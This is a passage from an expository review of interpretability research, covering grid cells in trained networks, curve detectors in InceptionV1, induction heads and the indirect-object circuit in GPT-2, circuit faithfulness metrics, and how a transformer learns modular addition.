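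The match with the brain was only partial. In a square arena the units formed rectangular grids, whereas rats have triangular ones even in square enclosures. The grids in hexagonal and triangular arenas were closer to triangular. Training on the task alone did not produce grids. Cueva and Wei had to add random noise to the units and set the speed to zero most of the time, so that the network had to keep track of its position despite the noise. They also had to add a penalty for large activations, which they compare to the energy neurons use to fire. The grids did not appear if either the noise or the penalty was missing.

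In the same year, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino and colleagues) reported hexagonal patterns in a network that also tracked position. This network was trained to output the activities of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. Each simulated cell was most active at its own preferred spot, and its activity fell off with distance as a Gaussian. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) offered a mathematical explanation of why such training could produce grids. In its own networks, the target for each place cell was instead a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition.

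### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how much these choices matter. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser, target and other settings. They concentrated on settings near those already known to produce grids, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit exceeded a threshold on the usual grid score. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but very few had grid cells.

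Whether grids appeared depended on the training target. Networks trained to output coordinates, or the activities of place cells with plain Gaussian bumps, did not develop them. Grids appeared with a particular kind of bump with an inhibitory surround, which real place cells do not have. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that Banino's setup produced no grids without dropout, and that Sorscher and colleagues had found that setup's hexagonal patterns indistinguishable from smoothed random noise.

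The shape of the target matters because, in the theory, training amplifies whichever spatial frequencies are strongest in the targets. A spatial frequency, k, is higher when a pattern repeats at shorter intervals, and k = 0 means a uniform level with no pattern. In one dimension, a Gaussian bump of width σ and area 1 contains frequency k with strength exp(−σ²k²/2). This is always largest at k = 0, so no grid should form. Now take a bump of width 1 and subtract another of the same area but width 2. The strength becomes

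exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²).

This is 0 at k = 0, 0.47 at k = 1 and 0.14 at k = 2, so a frequency close to 1 dominates and the units develop a repeating pattern. If both bumps were twice as wide, the pattern would repeat at twice the interval. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the target bumps determined the spacing of the grids. A single network almost always had just one spacing, while an animal has several groups of grid cells, each with its own spacing.

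Small details of the training target could remove the grids altogether. The earlier publications described the target as the difference between two Gaussians of equal height, but their code normalised each Gaussian first. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as published, no grids appeared. This can happen because, at equal height, the wider Gaussian has twice the area, so the strength at k = 0 is 1 − 2 = −1. This is larger in magnitude than the strength at any other frequency, and the sign doesn't matter because the theory uses the squares. They also tried 1,086 runs with Gaussian differences chosen to resemble the successful target. One run did better than the networks trained on that target, but two more runs with the same settings and different random seeds failed.

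Real place cells have firing areas of different sizes, and many cells have more than one firing area. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells this variety, the networks tracked position as accurately as before but no longer developed grids.

### The reply, and supervision through design

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues disputed the claim that the grid results were fragile in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They replied that hexagonal grids appear robustly when their earlier theory predicts them and are absent when it predicts none. If so, it matters little that few of the 11,000 networks had grids, because many were trained on targets for which the theory predicted none. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), they explain the hexagonal arrangement partly by the requirement that activations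 cannot be negative. They also report that their trained networks fit brain recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do.

The reply is convincing about plain Gaussian targets but less so about the settings in which the theory does predict grids. Schaeffer and colleagues had also trained networks in those settings, and most developed no grids. They also suggested a less interesting reason why networks may fit brain recordings well. The usual comparison predicts brain activity from a weighted sum of the network's units, which is easier when those units vary in more independent ways. Across several kinds of network, those with more varied activity did tend to fit better, though they call this evidence preliminary. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded that the grid cells in animals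 probably have a different origin.

Both sides accept that path integration alone is not enough to produce a hexagonal lattice and that the shape of the target matters. The networks had no loss term for hexagons, but the target largely determined whether a lattice could form and how far apart its points would be. Since the experimenters already knew which pattern they hoped to find, they could keep adjusting such choices until it appeared, which is direct supervision through design and can happen unintentionally.

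Cueva and Wei's result is harder to classify. Noise and an energy cost are constraints that real brains face, and neither specifies a lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids in networks that output coordinates, but they list a penalty on weights and none on activations, so it is unclear whether they repeated Cueva and Wei's experiment. Other design choices can also produce grids. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) rescales the velocity input so that a step of a given length changes the network's activations by the same amount in every direction. This rescaling was crucial for hexagonal patterns in its experiments.

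One can check for this kind of supervision by changing the choices that the task does not depend on and seeing whether the representation survives. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that variables a task requires will usually survive, while the exact pattern of single units will not. They argue that any network that finds ripe apples in photographs must represent round red objects somehow, but it can spread this representation over its neurons in many ways. In a modest version of the check, the structural probe found parse trees in both ELMo, which is recurrent, and BERT, which is a transformer, although neither design has any obvious connection to trees.

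## Reading an algorithm from the weights of an image classifier, 2020–2021

A team at OpenAI around Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata spent thousands of hours examining the neurons of InceptionV1 and the weights between them. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. The network already existed, so the team, unlike the grid-cell researchers, could not adjust the training to produce an expected pattern.

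Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks, which they described as deliberately speculative:

- **Features:** The basic units of a network are features that people can understand. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often to just one neuron.
- **Circuits:** Weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand.
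- **Universality:** Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compared its three claims about neural networks with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was wrong.

Even the claim about features was controversial. Some researchers argued that image networks rely mainly on texture, or that neurons that seemed meaningful had been misunderstood. The team chose curves as a test case because most researchers already accepted that neurons in the first layer detect edges, and a curve is only slightly more complicated. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that respond to them are only a few layers from the pixels, so a person can trace the whole computation.

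### Ten neurons for curves

The team identified ten curve detectors in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. Each activates most strongly on curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation. The team claimed that curves cause these activations and that colour and texture make little difference. It also claimed that the ten neurons together cover all orientations and that none of them has a meaningful second function.

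Feature visualisation tests whether curves cause the curve detectors to activate. It works like training, but adjusts the pixels of an image instead of the weights, to increase one neuron's activation. For the curve detectors it always produced curves, even when the procedure also rewarded variety among the images. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons, number 379, show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The visualisation makes this unlikely, because the procedure adds only what raises the activation, and it added curves. However, an image made to activate a neuron as strongly as possible reveals little about what causes the neuron's weaker activations.

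Cammarata sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated neuron 379. The team sampled a fixed number from each range of activation to avoid the bias of looking only at the strongest examples. Clear curves in the expected orientation produced the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker ones. Curves turned more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation produced the most negative values before ReLU.

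The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so the team also weighted each activation by its frequency. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases adds as much to the neuron's average as an activation of 5 that occurs 100 times. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. The team attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. When it traced the activations back to the previous layer, it found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. This explanation is plausible, but the tracing relies on what the previous layer's neurons detect, so it is a less independent check than his blind labels.

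The labels also don't show how many curves the neuron misses. Once the frequencies are taken into account, most images labelled as curves produced little or no activation. The team reported no figure for missed curves, because labelling errors would have dominated it. The photographs are therefore better evidence that a strong activation indicates a curve than that the neuron responds strongly whenever a curve is present.

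Drawn curves help with the second point because their orientation and radius are known exactly. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The detectors responded to a wide range of radii, and colouring or filling in a shape made little difference. To check that the detectors were not responding to every shape with the right orientation, the team also drew angles. These activated a detector less than curves did, and the activation increased step by step as the corner was rounded off. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

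To test whether the ten neurons detected ten different kinds of curved object, the team rotated photographs that activated one detector. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose, which suggests that the neurons detect the same thing at different angles.

These tests do not rule out a rare second function. The team concluded that any second function would have to be rare or produce only weak activations, and argued that the weak responses to edges and angles are by-products of how the neurons detect curves.

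### How the weights build a curve

Before ReLU, a curve detector's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of activations from the previous layer, taken over a 5 × 5 grid of positions. Each neuron in that layer therefore has 25 weights to a given curve detector. Olah and colleagues drew these weights as small pictures for simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights form a curve where the earlier and later detectors have similar orientations, and the weights along the curve are negative where the orientations are opposite.

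A smaller example shows why this arrangement works. In it, the previous layer detects short strokes that are rising, flat or falling from left to right. An arch has a rising stroke on its left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on its right. The arch detector has a weight of 1 for each of these strokes in its own position. A cup, an upside-down arch, has a falling stroke on its left and a rising one on its right, so the detector has a weight of −1 for each of those. It also has a constant of −1.5, which is added to the total.

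| Drawing | Weighted sum | Activation after adding −1.5 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pointed arch, without the flat stroke | 2 | 0.5 |
| Horizontal line through the top | 1 | 0 |
| Cup | −2 | 0 |

The pointed arch weakly activates the curve detector, even though none of the detector's weights serve to detect points. So a curve detector can respond to angles without having a second function.

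Rotating the arch a quarter turn clockwise makes its flat top an upright stroke on the right. A detector for the rotated arch therefore needs a positive weight from the earlier detector for upright strokes, positioned on the right. In general, the positions of the weights and the orientations of the earlier detectors must both rotate with the curve. InceptionV1's weights follow this pattern, which Olah and colleagues call equivariance.

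A convolutional network applies every detector at all positions by design, but not at all angles, so training must have produced the rotated copies of the curve detector. These copies also make it less likely that the curve-like pattern in one neuron's weights is a coincidence, because rotating a chance pattern would not predict the weights of the other curve detectors.

This reading of the weights is incomplete. InceptionV1 calculates these weighted sums in two stages with a ReLU in between, but the pictures show the product of the two sets of weights, which ignores the ReLU. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

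The researchers found more elaborate circuits in later layers. In one that spans four layers, separate neurons detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and the two pathways inhibit each other. A later neuron then responds to heads facing either way. The separate pathways surprised the researchers, because the network could have ignored direction from the start and detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. When they ablated a neuron that detects right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, so it uses that neuron.

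### A replacement written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation of the curve detectors by building a new network from it. A short program set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. Edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into clearer lines and small curves, and these combine into the final curve detectors. At each stage the neurons are rotated copies of one another, which reduces what a person has to specify by a factor of about 50.

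The researchers then showed both networks the same drawn curves. The handwritten neurons' activations approximated those of the neurons in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations.

Building a detector is a stricter test of understanding than describing one. "Lines combine into curves" could describe many networks, including some that detect curves badly or not at all. A program must specify a number for every connection, so anything missing from the explanation can make the detector fail. In the arch example, a description could easily omit the constant of −1.5 and still sound complete, but a detector built from that description would respond to a horizontal line.

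A successful replacement shows that the explanation is sufficient to detect curves, but a different process could produce similar activations, just as the counting and comparing networks both compute exclusive-or. So the argument that InceptionV1 uses this process also depends on the patterns in its own weights. The handwritten network was less robust to colour and texture than the original, so the explanation must leave out the effects of some of InceptionV1's weights. A match on drawn curves also doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the handwritten neurons replaced its own.

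### Other networks and missing curves

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors in several other convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained on photographs of scenes instead of ImageNet. The same networks contained high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These probably help find an object's boundary against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such neurons, so they can't have found them by looking for a shape they already had in mind.

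But these comparisons concerned what the neurons respond to, and Olah and colleagues set a higher standard for universality, which requires finding matching features over several layers of many networks and showing that the weights between those features also match. A high correlation between two neurons does not establish that they detect the same feature, because detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies would often be active together. The networks that Olah and colleagues compared were also all convolutional and trained on photographs, so they might share solutions that other designs or kinds of data would not favour.

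The ten curve detectors also left gaps between some orientations in the original tests, which the team explained partly by "double curve" neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to this layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in the gaps, where no single neuron did.

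One double-curve neuron contributed mainly to three features. Two of them each responded to one of its curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature activations. As the penalty increased, the feature that responded to both curves became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but the penalty influences which features an autoencoder learns. The experiment also does not test whether later layers use the two curves separately. Gorton presents the results as a very early report based on examples, so they do not show how often such splits succeed across the network.

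The new curve features support the idea that features are directions, but they make single neurons look like a less reliable guide to features. Examining the ten neurons one at a time could not have revealed a curve detector spread over several neurons.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons respond to features that seem unrelated but aren't. In the layer after the curve detectors, one neuron responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so all three curves belong to one kind of object.

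Other neurons are harder to explain this way. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this neuron produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a subtle property that they share. The researchers call such neurons polysemantic and suspect that networks use them to store more features than there are neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition.

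Polysemantic neurons obstruct the method that worked for curves. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, there are 25 possible relationships between those meanings. One set of weights covers all 25, so a person can't tell from the weights alone which ones the network uses. Olah and colleagues regarded this as a major challenge to their whole programme, and hoped researchers would find a way to separate the meanings or to train networks whose neurons don't mix them.

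## Attention heads that copy patterns and track names, 2021–2025

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small language models with one or two layers of attention heads. They left out MLP layers because they had made little progress in understanding them. A transformer without MLP layers has no neurons, so polysemantic neurons can't make its weights harder to interpret. Removing these layers is a drastic simplification, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, but it lets a person multiply out the remaining weights into tables that relate tokens to one another.

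### Where to look and what to copy

At each position i, an attention head reads the residual stream x_j at that position and at every earlier one. It then adds this to the residual stream at i:

Σ_j A_ij · W_OV x_j, where A_ij = softmax_j(x_iᵀ W_QK x_j).

The matrix W_QK gives each position a score, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The matrix W_OV determines what the head adds for each position it attends to. Researchers can study the two matrices separately.

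In a one-layer model, both matrices act directly on the original tokens, so each expands into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each table about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues looked at the largest entries and found one head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the first table directs attention to an earlier "keep". The second table then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the second table doesn't depend on the current token, the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, an error that would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

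Most heads in the one-layer model copy, meaning they raise the probability of the token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues measured this with the eigenvalues of the second table. A positive eigenvalue means that a weighted group of tokens raises its own probability. A random table should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but 10 of the model's 12 heads had mostly positive ones. This doesn't prove that those heads copy every token, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the probability of some tokens when the head attends to them.

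Elhage and colleagues say they understand this model the way one might understand a large database. They can explain all of its algorithms, but it has far too many entries for a person to keep in mind.

### The induction algorithm

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what the first layer wrote. Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens. Since B followed A last time, it is a reasonable guess for the next token. A single layer can't find B by this rule, because a head's score for the second position depends on the token there, B, and not on the token before it. Two heads can do it together:

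1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies its token into the residual stream. The second position now contains B and also the information that A came before it.
2. At the last position, a head in the second layer compares the current token, A, with the recorded predecessor at each position. Only the second position matches.
3. This head copies the token at the matching position, B, and so raises its probability as the next token.

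If a match has a score of 4 and everything else has a score of 0, softmax gives these weights:

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The second-layer head is called an induction head. Its rule applies to any A and B, so Elhage and colleagues tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the right tokens, even though memorizing common phrases could not help with such text.

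The weights were also consistent with the explanation. An induction head needs one table that matches the current token with recorded predecessors and another that copies. Both tables had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their strong connection to the first layer, which does not by itself make the eigenvalues positive. They later corrected a software error that had hidden other connections. Two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head explanation simplifies how this model works.

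*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a comment describing a test in which Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the heads' attention scores in similar two-layer models with handwritten rules. Always attending to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss added by ablating the first head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Like the handwritten curve detectors, these rules reproduce most of what the component does, but not all of it.

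A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, use positions instead of recorded predecessors. An earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Both mechanisms lead the model to predict B, so its behaviour alone would not show which one it uses.

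### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain how language models use context in general. They analysed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights, and counted a head as an induction head if it behaved like one on repeated random tokens. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, by comparing the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th.

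In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short window early in training, then stayed roughly constant. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and somewhat earlier in the small models. The one-layer model developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

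The changes in individual predictions also fit the algorithm. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Still, something else might cause both changes. For example, the model might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. Each position has a key, a list of numbers that other positions compare with their own contents. They replaced the key k_j with

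s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1),

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. The key can now contain the previous token without any help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This makes it unlikely that the original timing was a coincidence, though it doesn't show that larger models rely on induction heads to the same extent. Other conditions also affect the timing. For instance, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slow the emergence of these heads.

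Ablation gave the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed one head's output at a time while holding all attention weights fixed. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because an MLP layer may combine the outputs of several heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their larger models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion weights. They rated their own evidence as follows:

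| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, without MLP layers | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

After the sudden change, the measure gives about the same value for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure misses because its comparison starts at the 50th token.

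### Few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and the model must complete another. This is a narrower ability than the one Olsson and colleagues measured, but they found heads in their largest model that copy random sequences and also perform more abstract matching. One attends to the corresponding word when the model translates a sentence. Another, given lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly across the four categories. These selected examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but they provide little evidence of how often the heads play that role.

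Later ablations extended the causal evidence to models with billions of weights, at least for artificial patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights on synthetic token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance accuracy and made the largest much less accurate, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of random other heads had little or no effect.

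Tasks that depend on meaning also seem to involve heads other than induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on tasks such as forming plurals and naming capitals. Researchers call the heads with the largest causal effect function-vector heads, because their combined output represents the task. These heads attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but several did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

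*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and concluded that the two are distinct but correlated mechanisms. The correlation complicates ablation, because removing the heads that score highest on induction may also remove some that encode the task. The evidence that induction heads copy repeated patterns is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are responsible for few-shot learning.

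### Mary, John and the drink

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. They gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm for this task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

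A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token and then converts these scores into probabilities. The main measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases. The task is still a common benchmark. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly.

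Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" with its predecessor |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Move information about the repeated name to the end and steer attention away from it |
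| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name mainly when the name movers are missing |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. The induction heads would normally help to predict "went", the word after the first "John", but in this circuit their output unexpectedly indicates where the first "John" is.

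### Path patching

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. Ordinary activation patching would not have been enough, because changing one head also changes every later head that reads from it. They developed path patching to measure only the direct effect of a sender, such as one head, on a receiver, such as the output or another head's input:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store all activations.
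2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every head at its stored original output, except for the sender, which gets its output from the other sentence. Recalculate the MLP layers.
3. Record what the receiver would get as input. Since all the other heads are fixed, only a path from the sender that bypasses them can have changed it.
4. Run the original sentence once more with this input in the receiver. Let everything later respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

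Patching three heads in the last layers caused a large drop when the output was the receiver. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the heads' W_OV matrices. The name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then made these heads, the name movers, the receiver, which led them to the four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards from those.

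A further experiment tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that gave false information about which name was repeated, about where it first stood, or about both. The logit difference was approximately

2.31·P + 0.99·T.

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it gives the other name. When both were correct, the difference was 3.55. When both were reversed, it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John". The heads' activations can therefore misrepresent which name was repeated, as Harding's criteria for representation require. The formula also shows that the heads mainly pass on a location and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

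The explanation that the model relies on repetition also predicts that repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that repeated "John" again lowered the rate to 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

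### Backup heads and three tests

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the correct name, and the negative name movers had become less negative. Wang and colleagues selected eight of the heads that compensated, using a threshold they call arbitrary. Four resemble the name movers, and the other four vary in behavior. The researchers suggest that dropout taught the model to tolerate missing parts, but they did not test this.

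Backup heads can make an incomplete circuit look complete. If head X adds 3 to the logit difference, and head Y adds 3 only when X is missing, then a circuit containing only X performs as well as the whole model. But when X is ablated, the circuit's logit difference drops to 0 while the model's stays at 3.

Wang and colleagues therefore used three tests. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, and let F be the average logit difference when everything outside the named set is ablated. The notation C∖K means C without the heads in K. The tests are:

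- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there should be a set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In the example, the circuit {X} is faithful but incomplete. Adding Y makes it complete. Removing Y alone does not change the score, but removing it once X is gone lowers the score from 3 to 0, so Y also passes the minimality test.

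The circuit in GPT-2 small retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Because logits are logarithmic, this means the circuit made the correct name about 22 times as probable as the other name, compared with 35 times in the full model. Every head passed the minimality test, but the bar was low. Removing a head had to change the logit difference by only 1% of its original value, after some chosen set of other heads had already been removed.

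The circuit's main weakness was completeness. The gap between the circuit and the full model was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the model must perform the task partly in ways that the circuit doesn't capture.

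A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would have been the better explanation by that test alone. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes showed that it was less complete than the larger circuit, but the two did about equally badly on the worst sets found by search.

The circuit also omits the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. The model still performed well without any one of these layers except the first, but it could not do the task when all the later ones were removed together. The 26 heads therefore explain how information about names moves through the model, but not the whole computation. A preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium also found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of them did not attend to the names.

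### How much the score depends on the ablation

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in what they ablated, at which positions, and what they replaced it with. Some ran the model on the original input and ablated everything outside the circuit, while others ran it on an altered input and restored only the circuit.

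The choice of replacement value changes the task that the circuit has to perform. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three different names. The original sentences all contained a repeated name, so averaging over them would have preserved the fact that some name was repeated, and the circuit would no longer have needed to detect the repetition.

Miller and colleagues also point out that Wang and colleagues described a circuit of particular connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves all connections between the remaining heads open, including those that the proposed circuit says are unnecessary. Ablating individual connections is a stricter test. When Miller and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit and other published circuits, they found that apparently minor changes of method strongly affected the scores. They conclude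 that a score depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the circuit. This doesn't undo the evidence for what individual heads do, such as the name movers' copying, but it means that a score such as "87% faithful" is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation method was used.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. They examined six published circuits. The synthetic ones, which people had written directly into a model's weights, matched the ideal, so the standard can be met. The circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees. These weaker results could mean that researchers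 had drawn the circuits' boundaries in the wrong places, or that trained models spread a task over more components than a small circuit can contain.

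## Modular addition, the most completely explained learned algorithm, 2022–2026

Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again at 0 when it reaches a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are only p² pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can test a network on every pair.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small algorithmic tasks and found that some reached perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after fitting all their training examples. They called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

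In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

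### Adding on circles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these with the identities
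   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc).
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit for c.

The cosine of 0 is 1, its highest value, so the correct answer gets the highest score. No step has to subtract p, because a full turn around the circle has the same effect. With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the position of 2.

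These are the scores for 5 + 4 with one frequency and with two:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −1.123 |
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.401 |
| **2** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.623 | 0.401 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −1.123 |
| 5 | −0.901 | −0.277 |
| 6 | −0.901 | −0.277 |

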